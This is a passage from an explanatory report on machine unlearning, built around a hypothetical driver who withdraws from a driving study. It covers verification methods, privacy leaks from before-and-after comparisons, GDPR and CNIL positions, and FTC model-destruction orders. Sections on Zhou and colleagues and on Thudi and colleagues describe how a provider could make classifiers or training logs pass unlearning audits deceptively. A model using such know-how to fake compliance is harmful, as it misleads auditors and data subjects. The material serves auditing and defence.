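This is the most relevant of the experiments on policies, because it starts from a list of records to delete and includes retrained policies as a baseline. The records came from simulations rather than people, but a list of P's drives could take their place. The comparison with retraining is weaker than it looks, because two policies can earn similar rewards overall and still behave differently in the few situations P's data covered.

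Gong and colleagues' definition of forgetting is a bigger problem. They treat a trajectory as forgotten if the policy performs worse in the situations in that trajectory. This assumes that those situations become unfamiliar once the trajectory is removed. P's situations would remain familiar because 999 other drivers also approached pedestrian crossings, and a policy trained on their data would be able to handle them. Deliberately making the brakes perform worse at the crossings P used would move the policy away from the retrained one and could put pedestrians at risk. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that it is uncertain whether approximate unlearning satisfies the law.

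## Checking that the influence is gone

Suppose the company sends P a letter saying it has removed P's influence from the value model and the brakes. It could send the same letter whether it had retrained both, used an approximate method that removed too little, or done nothing.

### Who can see what

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for verifying unlearning and distinguishes three roles. A data owner asks for the removal, a model provider carries it out, and an auditor judges whether it worked. In the driving study, P is the data owner, the company is the model provider, and the auditor might be a regulator or an independent laboratory.

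| Who | What they can normally see | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| P | How the cars behave, and a copy of the log if P asked for one | Which data the company trained on, and whether it changed the weights |
| The company | The log, the old and new weights, and its own training records | That its lineage records are complete |
| The auditor | Whatever the company hands over | That nothing is missing, and that the cars run the model the auditor inspected |

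Almost every check needs P's 100 choices, so the company should erase the log of those choices last, and P may want to ask for a copy before then.

In their survey, Xue and colleagues divide the checks into behavioural checks of how a model responds to inputs and parametric checks of its weights or how training produced them. Parametric checks are usually more reliable but require more access. They cite research in which a model passed one check and failed another, and warn that providers could publish only favourable results. The company should therefore choose its checks before it sees any results.

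### Comparing the model with a retrained one

The most direct check is to compare the altered model with one trained from scratch without P. For the hand-control value, this shows exactly how far one Newton step fell short.

To check a neural network, researchers usually compare the models' outputs rather than their weights. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* why the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure. Neurons can swap places without changing what a network computes, so two networks can give identical answers with very different weights.

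Some ways of comparing outputs are still misleading. Suppose the company checks how often the model's most likely choice matches what P did. With P's data, the hand-control rate is 70%, so the most likely choice is always "give way", which matches 20 of P's 100 choices. Without P's data, the rate is 75.6%, but the most likely choice is still "give way", so it matches the same 20. The company would see no change, although the learned rate had risen by 5.6 percentage points.

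The company could instead measure the model's average loss on P's choices, which depends on the probability the model gave each one. The loss should rise from 1.03 to 1.18. If it rose to 2, the company would have changed the model too much.

The drawback of this check is that a company that has already retrained its model can use the retrained one. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on comparison with a retrained model "generally not auditable" and proposes a test of statistical independence instead. The comparison is more useful for trying out a removal method. The company could apply the method to a smaller model, or to the data of a few randomly chosen drivers, and retrain only for those trials. Good results would be evidence, but not proof, that the method also worked for P.

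### Membership inference after unlearning

Membership inference can show whether a model still fits P's data suspiciously well, but it needs adapting. The usual version distinguishes a model trained on a record from one trained without it. After a removal, the test must instead distinguish a model that trained on the record and then unlearned it from one trained without it.

Hayes and colleagues built a test to check whether unlearning has removed a record's influence. They train many comparison models, called shadow models. Some learn a record and then unlearn it, and others never see it. For each record, the researchers fit one bell curve to the scores from each group, then check which curve better explains the score from the model under test. If unlearning worked perfectly, the two curves would coincide and the test would do no better than chance.

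Many earlier evaluations used a single rule for all records, which can fail badly for unusual people. The hand-control value gives an average loss of about 0.61 on a driver who gives way 70% of the time, but 1.03 on P even when P's data is in the model. A tester who counted anyone with a loss above 0.8 as a non-participant would conclude that P's data was gone even if the company had removed nothing. A test tailored to P would distinguish a loss of 1.03 from 1.18, the loss without P's data.

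To measure how much this matters, the team trained 256 image classifiers and had each one unlearn 40 different random sets of 200 images, producing 10,240 altered models. Before unlearning, both kinds of test were right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the two most effective unlearning methods, the single-rule test was right less than 55% of the time. The tailored test's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so the methods had protected people less than the single-rule test suggested.

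The team also fine-tuned Google's language model PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones (random strings, invented private details and false answers), then tried to remove 100 planted examples at a time. The tailored test stayed at least 80% accurate on everything except the random strings. Two rounds of one unlearning method made the random strings hard to detect, but further rounds made them easy to detect again because the model had become abnormally bad at predicting them. Similarly, if the company made its brakes behave too differently from P's choices, the difference would be a sign that P had taken part.

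Unlearning also affected people who hadn't asked for their data to be removed. One method made nearly 70% of the remaining images easier to identify as training data. The company should therefore test data from some of the drivers who stayed, as well as P's.

A tailored test takes a lot of compute. The language experiment required 2,400 models by the team's count, and was feasible only because the fine-tuning dataset was small. If the company's model passes, this shows that one attack couldn't distinguish it from models that never saw P's data. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) separates this kind of privacy from efficacy, which is whether the method removed the records. A model can leak nothing about P and still contain P's full contribution, as the overall rate of 70% does.

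### When the influence is too small to detect

The less P changed the model, the harder it is to confirm that the company has removed P's influence. Suppose the value model is a neural network, and its overall rate varies by chance between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. P's data shifts that rate by 0.05 points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The company would need about 1,570 runs with P's data and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the hand-control rate varied by the same amount, P's shift of 5.6 points would be about eleven standard deviations, and one run of each kind would be enough.

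Differential privacy limits how much one participant can change the probability of any training result, so it also sets an upper limit on how reliably a tester can detect that someone took part. If the company trained with ε = 1 for each participant, and a tester accepts wrongly flagging 1% of people who never took part, the test can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of those who did.

1. Take the set of all possible models that would lead the tester to flag P.
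2. If P's data wasn't in the training set, training produces a model from this set with a probability of 1%.
3. If P's data was in the training set, the probability can be at most exp(1) times as high, or about 2.7%.

No test with this false alarm rate can therefore detect more than about 2.7% of true participants, even if the tester has unlimited computing power and access to the model's weights.

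When training protects P this well, P can't confirm deletion from outside, because a test that finds nothing is very weak evidence that the data is gone. Suppose P thinks there is a 50% chance that the company removed the data. If the test finds nothing, P should raise that estimate to at most 50.4%, because the test would probably have found nothing even if the data were still there. A positive result could raise P's estimate that the data is still there from 50% to 73%, but P would get one at most 2.7% of the time even if the company had ignored the request.

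The limit applies only if ε covers everything P contributed. If the company set ε to 1 for each recorded choice, the ε for all 100 together would be 100, which wouldn't rule out detecting every participant. To get an ε of 1 for P, the company would need to set it to 0.01 per choice. The limit also weakens when the company releases more models trained on P's data. Two such models, each with an ε of 1, could let a tester detect up to 7.4% of participants.

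### Planted markers

P would have a better chance of checking from outside if P had hidden a recognisable pattern in the data before training. Xue and colleagues describe a method in which users put secret triggers into their own records, ask for deletion, then query the model and use a statistical test to see whether it still responds to the triggers. Another method watermarks text, and the owner uses a private key to look for the watermark in a language model's answers.

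If the model still responds to the marker, it has probably kept the marked records' influence. If it no longer responds, that is weaker evidence that the influence is gone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMS*, point out that markers are usually in extra records mixed in with the person's genuine ones. Approximate unlearning tends to weaken a model's response to the extra records much faster than its fit to the genuine ones, so the response could vanish while most of P's influence remained. Retraining avoids this problem because the company leaves out both sets of records. The marker test also needs many marked records.

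Wang and colleagues propose putting a secret seed into each genuine record without changing its label. The company trains its model on an additional task so that the model encodes whole records, including their seeds. The user trains a separate verifier to recognise the seed in the model's outputs. In their tests on three datasets, this worked for both exact and approximate unlearning. A larger seed is easier to verify but easier for the company to notice. The scheme assumes that the company trains honestly and cheats only when asked to delete data.

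Markers would be awkward to use in the driving study. P would have had to plant one before the company trained its model, and P cannot query the value model. A marker in P's driving could also be dangerous. If P always drove on when a yellow van was parked at the crossing, the brakes might be trained not to engage in that situation. A seed avoids altering P's choices, but the model must then encode a pattern unique to P, so the model is more likely to contain P's personal data.

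### Comparing internal representations

A company can also manipulate the outputs that an auditor checks. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested this with image classifiers whose outputs suggested successful unlearning although their internal processing of images hadn't changed. Three standard checks were based on accuracy, membership inference, and the difference between outputs before and after the supposed unlearning. On average, the deceptive classifiers passed these checks 97.0% of the time when the request was to remove a whole category of images, and 97.7% when it was to remove individual images.

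The paper proposes looking at internal representations instead, meaning the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes an input. The auditor runs the removed records through the old and new models and measures four changes:

- which of the network's units become active
- how far each record's representation has moved
- whether its nearest neighbours are still the same records
- how closely it still resembles other records of its kind.

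Any update can change a model's representations, so the auditor also runs a matched set of records that the company kept. The changes should be larger for the removed records than for the kept ones. To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the auditor shuffles the labels "removed" and "kept" many times and recalculates the difference each time. The model passes only if at least two of the four measures show a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

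This check accepted genuine unlearning 98.9% of the time for categories and 94.9% of the time for individual images. It rejected 99.5% and 99.8% of deceptive submissions, respectively. In one experiment, its accuracy on individual images fell from 95.7% to 77.4% without the matched records. The check takes seconds and doesn't require the weights or training records.

However, a company could pass the check without removing everything it was asked to remove. When Zhou and colleagues removed only three quarters of the requested images, the check accepted the result 64.7% of the time. Passing establishes that the model now processes the removed records differently and that the change is concentrated on them, but not that retraining would have caused the same change. A company that removed too much might therefore pass as well.

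An honest company might also fail the check. In the main tests on individual images, each request covered 10% of the records, but P contributed only 0.1% of the driving log. If removing P's data barely changes how the network processes P's choices, even a properly retrained model might not show a large enough difference to pass. The tests covered only image classifiers, and Zhou and colleagues leave generative models to later work. The check can't be used on a value model that stores only two rates, because it has no internal representations to compare.

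The auditor also has to trust that the system running the two models reports their internal numbers accurately. The method doesn't check that the company's cars use the model the auditor saw. The company must keep the old model until the check is over, so it should restrict access to that copy and delete it afterwards.

### Why weights alone can't prove removal

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove from a model's weights that it has unlearned a record, because training with or without that record can produce the same weights.

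Suppose another driver in the driving study, R, gave way in exactly 70 of 100 choices and now withdraws consent. The overall rate without R's choices is 69,930 out of 99,900, which is still exactly 70%. An auditor who finds 70% in the value model can't tell whether the company refitted it or ignored R's letter.

Something similar can happen in a neural network. Training usually processes records in batches and moves the weights according to each batch's average. Different batches can have almost the same average, so a batch without P's data could move the weights almost exactly as one with P's data did. Thudi and colleagues prove that, however small a difference the auditor tolerates, there are datasets for which somebody could replace every batch this way. The proof assumes that the model's owner can choose the batch size and collect unlimited new data.

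They also tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they found substitute batches that reproduced recorded training steps with an error of about one millionth.

This also undermines training logs as evidence. A log contains the weights saved during training and the data used between saves. An auditor can repeat the steps and check that they lead to the recorded weights. This check can catch someone who falsely claims to have trained a model, since they would have to invent the whole run. But the company has the genuine log, so if it were dishonest, it would have to falsify only the entries that involve P.

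One objection is that identical weights may do no harm. If the rate is 70% with or without R, the company has nothing to correct. The objection holds for R, but not in every case. Even if some unusual sequence of batches could have produced the company's weights without P, ordinary training without P might not have. So exact unlearning compares how probable each model is, not just whether it is possible. Thudi and colleagues reply that a company could also contrive its batch selection until the probabilities match. An auditor would therefore have to check how the company selected its batches.

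They conclude that a company can only show that it followed a suitable procedure, and that someone outside the company has to be able to audit it. This also applies to certified removal. Its guarantee is about an algorithm, so the auditor needs evidence that the company ran it and added the required noise. The experiment was small, and the researchers accept that a stricter check of the logs might detect their substitutes. Under their argument, weights can still be evidence of failure. If the hand-control value is still 0.85 after the company claims to have refitted it, the company has not removed P's influence.

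### Auditing the procedure

*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an unlearning algorithm as both a method for updating the model and a certificate that the method works. It describes test results as a helpful addition to the certificate but not enough by themselves. For full retraining, the certificate is trivial, since retraining is exact by definition. P still needs evidence that the company retrained the model, which an audit of the driving study could provide as follows.

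1. Before retraining, the company gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of the remaining data, the code and the settings. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes it.
2. The auditor checks the data against the lineage record to confirm that P's choices and everything derived from them are gone.
3. The auditor chooses the random seed, which determines the order of the data.
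4. The company retrains and saves its weights at regular intervals.
5. The auditor repeats randomly chosen parts of the run and compares the weights.
6. The auditor compares the fingerprint of the final policy with that of the software in the cars.

The third step makes it much harder to substitute batches, because the auditor can work out which records belong in each one. The fifth step is stronger if the auditor can demand an exact match. Thudi and colleagues assume that auditors must tolerate small rounding differences, but Abdullah X's exact replay suggests that a company with close control over its hardware and software may be able to meet a stricter standard.

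If the company passes, the auditor has good evidence that the recorded procedure turned the recorded data into the model in the cars. That evidence is only as reliable as the lineage record. If an engineer copied P's choices into another dataset under a different code, the auditor might approve a run that included them.

Cryptography could reduce how much the auditor has to see. Thudi and colleagues recommend research into verifiable computation, in which the company produces a mathematical proof that a particular program gave a particular result. The auditor can check the proof without repeating the whole calculation, and some kinds of proof also keep the data secret. But the proof covers only the data the company put into the program, so someone still has to confirm that this data didn't include P's choices. Zhou and colleagues add that proof systems depend on compatible algorithms, retained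 records or special infrastructure, so a company may be unable to introduce one after P's letter arrives.

### What a before-and-after comparison reveals

Evidence that the company removed P's data can also reveal what the data was. Suppose the company publishes the overall rate before and after P's withdrawal to prove that it has recalculated it. The first rate is 0.70 for 1,000 drivers, and the second is 0.7005005 for 999. Anyone can then calculate

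1,000 × 0.70 − 999 × 0.7005005 = 0.20

which is the rate at which P gave way. The earlier subtraction, for the hand-control drivers, required the other nine drivers' records. This one requires only the two published rates and the number of drivers. Either rate alone reveals almost nothing about P, but together they reveal P's rate exactly.

Researchers have found similar leaks in trained models. Xue and colleagues describe attacks that compare a model's responses before and after unlearning to identify which records the company removed. One version needs only the model's final decisions, so hiding its confidence scores may not prevent it.

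Other attacks reconstruct the records themselves. According to the survey, Bertran and colleagues reconstructed unlearned records from simple models, but their approach doesn't scale well to deep networks. Hu and colleagues had more success with complex networks by using gradient inversion, which works back from changes in a model to data that could have caused them. The survey presents reconstruction as a way to verify unlearning. An attacker could also use it to expose the person who asked for deletion, and the withdrawal itself may draw attention to that person's records.

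The simplest defence is to limit who can compare the two versions. The company can show them to an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential, then delete the old one. This won't work if the company has already published the old model or installed it in cars that other people can examine.

Handling withdrawals together also helps. If fifty drivers leave at once and the company publishes one new rate, subtraction gives only the fifty drivers' average. But someone who knows how the other forty-nine behaved could still work out P's rate.

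Rounding to the nearest percentage point hides P's behaviour in the large group but not in the small one. The overall rate is 70% before and after, which is consistent with any behaviour by P. The hand-control rate changes from 70% to 76%, so anyone who compares those two figures can work out, even allowing for rounding, that P gave way between 7 and 25 times out of 100.

Random noise gives stronger protection. If the company adds noise of scale 0.001 to each overall rate, as differential privacy with an ε of 1 requires, estimating P's rate by subtraction multiplies that noise by about a thousand. The estimate would be wrong by about 1.5 on average, although the true rate must lie between 0 and 1. P couldn't use the published rates to check the company's claim either, and would need an auditor with access to the original figures.

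## Weighing removal against its costs, and what to do if it is refused

Refitting the value model without P takes the company seconds, but retraining the brakes and every model derived from them could be far more expensive, so the company may want to refuse that part of P's request. France's data protection authority has published guidance, in a version dated 5 January 2026, on when a controller can refuse.

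### CNIL's balance

CNIL holds that if a model contains personal data, people have rights over the model as well as the training data. It doesn't treat those rights as absolute, and it lets the controller weigh its own interests against the person's.

The person's interest in removal depends on how sensitive the data is and what harm its disclosure could cause. False information also counts, such as a chatbot's claim that someone is a criminal or dead. This interest is weighed against the controller's freedom to conduct a business. The weight given to that freedom depends on whether removal is practical, how much computing, staff time and money it would take, and how much it would damage the environment.

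CNIL gives two examples. In the first, a large language model trained on many public sources gives users accurate information about the roles of certain public figures. One of them asks to be erased from the model. Because retraining would be very expensive, the developer may in principle refuse. In the second, a model for insurance companies learned from real claims. It isn't anonymous, because anonymity would have made it perform worse. A claimant discovers that certain questions make the model reveal information about the settlement of his claim. The controller must in principle propose a way to meet his request.

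Both of these cases are fairly easy. CNIL gives no example of a private person's sensitive data being in a model that is very expensive to retrain.

P's use of hand controls is health data, which strengthens P's case for removal. But the brakes don't output information about any driver, and few people can query the value model, so the risk of disclosure is low. CNIL's test also gives little weight to objections like P's to military use, which aren't about disclosure. Cost could be a reason to delay retraining the brakes, but not to leave the value model as it is, so the company should weigh removal separately for the brakes and the value model.

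This balance may not apply to P. CNIL explains it by linking erasure to the right to object, which a controller can resist if it has compelling grounds. P withdrew consent instead, and Article 17(1)(b) then requires erasure unless another legal basis applies, with no exception for cost. CNIL doesn't limit its test to objections, so a French company has some support for relying on it, but a court could read the article more strictly.

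CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy and allows controllers to retrain periodically, so that one run deals with several requests. The controller must respond as soon as possible and within one month. It can extend the deadline by two months if requests are complex or numerous, but must tell the person. If P's letter arrives on 1 March, the company has until 1 April, or until 1 June with an extension. If it can't retrain by then, it can consider filtering the model's outputs until the next training run.

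Annual retraining would fit this timetable badly. If letters arrive evenly through the year, about three quarters of participants would wait longer than three months.

### Whether Article 17 requires full retraining

Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argued in *Algorithms that forget* (2023) that a person can demand full retraining. Grasshoff and colleagues quote them as saying that such a request "has a legal basis in Art. 17 of the GDPR" because full retraining is the only current unlearning method with a proven guarantee.

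That premise is too broad as a general claim, since Guo and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for certain simple models, but it is closer to the truth for deep networks. The wording of the GDPR also helps their case. The duties to inform other organisations about an erasure allow for cost or disproportionate effort, but Article 17(1), which covers the controller's own copy, does not. CNIL's reply rests on the freedom to conduct a business, which Grasshoff and colleagues trace to Recital 4. A recital can guide how a court reads an article, but it isn't binding as an article is.

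The argument for retraining still depends on the model containing personal data, so P has a weak claim to a new overall rate and a much stronger claim to a new hand-control rate.

The think tank CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, takes nearly the opposite position. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) would allow retraining only "as a very last resort". It bases this largely on how costs rise over a model's life. Deleting a record before training costs almost nothing, while retraining a state-of-the-art model afterwards can cost millions of dollars in computing alone. Large developers can spread such costs over many users, and small ones often can't. (Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.)

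CERRE presents CNIL as taking the same approach, but CNIL puts retraining first and turns to filters when retraining isn't possible or would be disproportionate. The cost argument applies mainly to very large models, so it is no reason for the driving company to avoid recalculating two rates.

A third position is that individual requests call only for exclusion from future training. Divija Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, defends it in an IAPP article, *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. According to Kota, privacy teams delete the person's source data everywhere and keep it out of later training runs, fine-tuning and feedback loops. A company can guarantee and audit this today, but unlearning isn't yet reliable.

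Kota attaches three conditions: the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model isn't memorising or leaking data. If any of these fails, the company should reconsider a planned retraining. Kota acknowledges that no regulator has tested the position in enforcement.

Spreading one person's influence across billions of parameters doesn't make its effect smaller, although part of the argument is that this dilutes it. P moves the hand-control rate by 5.6 percentage points whether the model stores that rate in one number or in a billion. Someone who knows the other nine drivers' totals can also work out P's choices from the rate, so under Kota's own conditions the hand-control value may need retraining.

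Exclusion is a reasonable answer for the overall rate, as long as the company eventually trains a new model from scratch instead of only fine-tuning the old weights.

### When many people leave

Kota's condition that a request comes from one person is harder to apply than it seems, because people who withdraw together may each write separately. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 drivers give way 75% of the time on average. The other 100, including P, drive mostly on fast rural roads, where stopping suddenly is riskier, and average 25%. The overall rate is (900 × 75% + 100 × 25%) / 1,000, or 70%. The rural drivers then learn that the company has licensed its software for military vehicles, and half of them withdraw. If these fifty also average 25%, the new rate is

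(900 × 75% + 50 × 25%) / 950 = 72.4%

| Rural drivers who leave | Learned rate | Stored gap in value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 70.05% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 70.2% | 0.86 |
| 50 | 72.4% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 75.0% | 1.10 |

The company could truthfully tell each of the fifty drivers that leaving out their data alone would not change the stored value. But leaving out the data of all fifty changes it from 0.85 to 0.96. The company should therefore measure the combined effect of everyone who has withdrawn since it last trained the model. Otherwise it can refuse every request because each one is negligible on its own.

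The direction of the change matters as well as its size. If fifty drivers chosen at random had left, and everyone in each group behaved like the group's average, the overall rate would typically have moved by about a tenth of a percentage point. It moves more than twenty times as far here because the drivers who left were disproportionately rural. They left over the military contract, which has nothing to do with how often anyone should give way, but the model now reflects rural driving less well.

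### How removal affects other people

Unusual people may get less protection from unlearning. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested this partly with emails from the energy company Enron, in which Houston's area code appears 135,307 times and Allentown's appears once. They made a second version of the emails they planned to unlearn, replacing the area code with the rarest one and changing nothing else. They then unlearned each version and compared the result with a model retrained without those emails.

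The rare versions leaked at least 20% more in most combinations of six unlearning methods, three attacks, three datasets and two language models. "Minority" means any value that is rare in the data, so the result covers more than demographic groups. If the company tests its method on randomly chosen drivers, most of them will be ordinary, and it will probably overestimate how well the method works for P.

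Removing some people's data can also harm those whose data remains. *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) examined models that learn from linked records, using German credit data with gender as the sensitive attribute. Deleting records from the disadvantaged group worsened predictions and increased bias more than deleting the same share of the privileged group's records.

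Sharding can leave some models with no data from a small group even before anyone withdraws, and Bourtoule and colleagues note that withdrawals leave the shards with even less data. But sharding doesn't always make a model less fair. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with full retraining and another unlearning method on three datasets, and sharding gave the fairest results when deletions fell unevenly across the data. A company therefore has to measure how sharding affects the groups in its own data.

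Researchers have proposed ways to limit this harm. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) includes a fairness term in the loss, then approximates retraining with that same term. The paper simulates random deletions, deletions from the minority and deletions from the majority. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) introduces a benchmark for models that process images and text. Its two goals are that the model should act as if the removed data had never existed and that uneven requests shouldn't bias its predictions.

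These goals can conflict. In the driving study, if the company acts as if the fifty rural drivers had never taken part, the model learns 72.4% instead of 70%, which represents rural drivers less well. To meet the second goal, the company has to do more than remove their data.

The effect can also reach similar groups. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines whether a model that forgets one group shifts its predictions onto similar groups that remain. If all ten hand-control drivers withdrew, the company's software would still encounter cars with hand controls and have to treat their drivers as some other kind of driver.

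#### Exposing the people who remain

Removing some people's data can also reduce the privacy of those who stay. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on 50,000 pictures and used membership inference to find the 5,000 easiest to identify as training data. They removed those, retrained from scratch and repeated the attack on the other 45,000.

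When set to wrongly flag only 0.01% of pictures outside the training data, the attack originally identified 1.5% of all the training pictures but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were later kept. After the most exposed pictures were removed, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000. The removal had made some of them about as easy to identify as the removed pictures had been.

The researchers ruled out several explanations. Removing 5,000 random pictures had almost no effect, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. Spare capacity in the network wasn't the cause either, since adding 5,000 unrelated outliers didn't reverse the change. Their explanation is that an unusual picture hides slightly less unusual ones like it. In one case, removing ten carefully chosen pictures raised the attack's accuracy on another picture from 66% to 81%.

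Better unlearning wouldn't prevent this, because Carlini and colleagues saw it even after fully retraining the models. It could happen among the hand-control drivers if P's departure leaves someone else as the most unusual of the nine. One departure is a much smaller change than removing a tenth of the data, but the effect depends on a few similar records, so it could still matter in a small group.

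Carlini and colleagues also warn that an attacker could expose a chosen target by requesting the removal of records that hide them. The company should repeat its privacy tests on the remaining drivers after each removal, since a result from before P left may no longer hold.

### Whether representativeness can justify keeping P's influence

The company could argue that P's withdrawal harms other people. Rural drivers and pedestrians need brakes suited to rural roads, and drivers who use hand controls need software suited to how they drive. On this view, P's wish to leave counts for less than everyone else's interest in an accurate model.

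Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) describes a related problem with genetic data. If one sibling agrees to share their genome and the other asks for deletion, it isn't clear whose right should prevail, because the siblings share much of their genetic data. The article also describes an AI model as an asset for the whole population and suggests considering privacy rights at the level of a family or group.

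The comparison with driving is limited, because P's choices aren't partly another driver's in the way that siblings share genes. A group right would also require deciding who speaks for the ten hand-control drivers. If the majority decided, nine people could keep P's data in the model against P's will, although each of them had joined with a personal right to leave.

There is also a practical answer to the company's argument. An accurate model needs data about people like P, and that data need not come from P. After the fifty rural drivers leave, the company can count each of the other fifty twice:

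(900 × 75% + 50 × 2 × 25%) / 1,000 = 70%

This restores the original rate without using data from the people who withdrew, as long as the remaining drivers behave similarly. The company should base the weights on an outside source, such as traffic statistics on how much driving is rural, because using the old mix of participants would bring back a little of what the fifty contributed.

Weighting works less well as more people leave. Each remaining rural driver now has twice as much influence on the result and is probably easier to detect in it. If 99 of the 100 left, the last one would have to count a hundred times. If they all left, there would be nobody to weight, and the company would have to recruit new participants or tell its customers that the software isn't suitable for rural roads.

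According to CERRE, the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. A proposed Article 4a would extend this to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, if the processing is strictly necessary to deal with certain harmful biases. The company might want to keep hand-control records for that purpose, but it would struggle to show that it strictly needed P's if it could recruit another hand-control driver. Checking brakes for bias is also a different purpose from continuing to run brakes that P's data shaped.

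Safety is the company's best argument. If P's 80 refusals were its main evidence that late stops are dangerous with hand controls, retraining without P could make the brakes worse for every hand-control driver. The company shouldn't release such a model. It could delay the release while it runs track tests or recruits replacements, and tell P why that takes time. This risk would justify a short delay, but not keeping P's influence indefinitely, unless the research exception or another legal basis applied.

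A similar answer applies when an unlearning method damages a model. Grasshoff and colleagues consider it unclear whether such damage can justify a refusal, and note that the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to stay accurate. But if retraining would avoid the damage, the company has a reason to retrain the model instead, and a much weaker reason to refuse P altogether.

### Filters

A filter blocks or changes a model's output without changing its weights. CNIL accepts filters as a fallback if the controller demonstrates that they work and that users can't get around them. It prefers general rules, such as software that detects names in the output and replaces them, to a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. A blacklist itself needs protection, and it can reveal who is on it. If a chatbot discusses everyone except one person, users may infer that this person objected.

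Filters suit cases where a model discloses a fact. In CNIL's insurance example, a filter that reliably blocked settlement details would remove most of the harm to the claimant. Grasshoff and colleagues are more doubtful because researchers have documented ways around filters. They see little role for filters except as an emergency measure.

In the driving study, a filter would have nothing to block because no sentence or figure about P ever appears. P's influence is in the hand-control value, a number that helps determine when the cars brake. The company could stop employees from looking up this value, which would make it harder for them to work out P's choices, but the cars would go on using it.

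A better temporary measure would be to replace the hand-control version of the software with the general version until the company retrains. Both rates happen to be 70%, so the cars might brake much as before, but P barely affects the general rate. Hand-control drivers would lose software designed for them, so the company should first check that the general version is safe for them.

### Retiring the model

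If the company can't correct the model, it can stop using it. This ends P's influence on the cars, provided the company also retires every model derived from the old one. It can then return to a version that predates P's data or wait until it has trained a replacement.

Retiring the model affects many more people than P. Customers lose the software, and the other 999 drivers' contributions go unused. This is hard to justify for a single request about a small influence, but easier when many requests have accumulated or a replacement is nearly ready. In the meantime, a fixed retirement date lets P know when the model will go out of use, unlike an open-ended refusal.

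The company shouldn't archive the old weights after it stops using them, because storing personal data is still processing. It also shouldn't train the replacement to copy the old model's outputs, since that could pass on P's influence.

### Orders to destroy models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes forced companies to delete models. Cohen and colleagues treat the Everalbum case as the first such order, but Mintz (2024), a law firm, traces the remedy to a 2019 case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The FTC ordered the consultancy to delete any algorithms derived even partly from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement that the FTC had let companies keep such technology in other cases where they broke data protection law.

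Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it turned on face recognition automatically for most users and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those people's photos and videos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. According to Mintz, it had ninety days to destroy the models, including any developed only partly from the illegally collected data.

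WW, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that WW and its subsidiary Kurbo had collected children's personal information without their parents' permission. The settlement required them to delete the information they had illegally collected from children under 13, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. In December 2023 the FTC also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed with them.

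The FTC may now use this remedy less. On 30 March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). Law360 reported that he still considered every option available but wanted a remedy to solve the actual problem. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices.

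These orders followed allegations that companies had collected or used data improperly, whereas P gave valid consent, so they only weakly support destroying a model because one participant later withdrew. The Everalbum case comes closest, because part of the complaint concerned a broken promise to delete. The driving company would create a similar problem for itself if it told P that it had removed P's influence when it had only erased the log. A destruction order would also discard what the other 999 drivers contributed, including those who wanted the study to succeed.

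### What a refusal must tell the participant

Under Article 12(4) of the GDPR, a controller that doesn't act on a request must tell the person why, without delay and within one month of receiving it. It must also tell them they can complain to a data protection authority and go to court. If the company only needs more time, it must tell P about the extension and explain why within the same month.

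CNIL adds that a controller relying on an exception should have warned people of it when first informing them about the processing. A company that mentions the limits on erasure only after P has asked for erasure is already in a weak position.

If the driving company says only that retraining would be disproportionate, P has little to challenge. It could instead write that it has erased P's 100 entries and refitted the value model, but hasn't retrained the braking system. It should then give the estimated cost of that retraining, the measured effect of P's data, any temporary protection and the date of the next training run. It should also say whether that run will start from weights that predate P's data. If tests couldn't rule out that the model memorised something about P, CNIL recommends telling P so.

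Some companies may reply that they can't identify anyone inside a model. CNIL accepts that this is often true, and asks controllers to let people supply extra information that could help. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that this reasoning could become "a dangerous loophole" if read too broadly. That reply wouldn't be a good answer to P, because the company has P's choices in its log under P's name or code. It can find them there and retrain without them, so it doesn't need to find them in the weights.

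CNIL warns that if unlearning techniques improve, controllers may have to grant requests they can refuse today. The company should therefore keep a coded record of whom it refused and why, and review those requests whenever it retrains or adopts a new method. It doesn't need to keep P's driving choices for this, since retraining from scratch uses only the data of the people who stayed.

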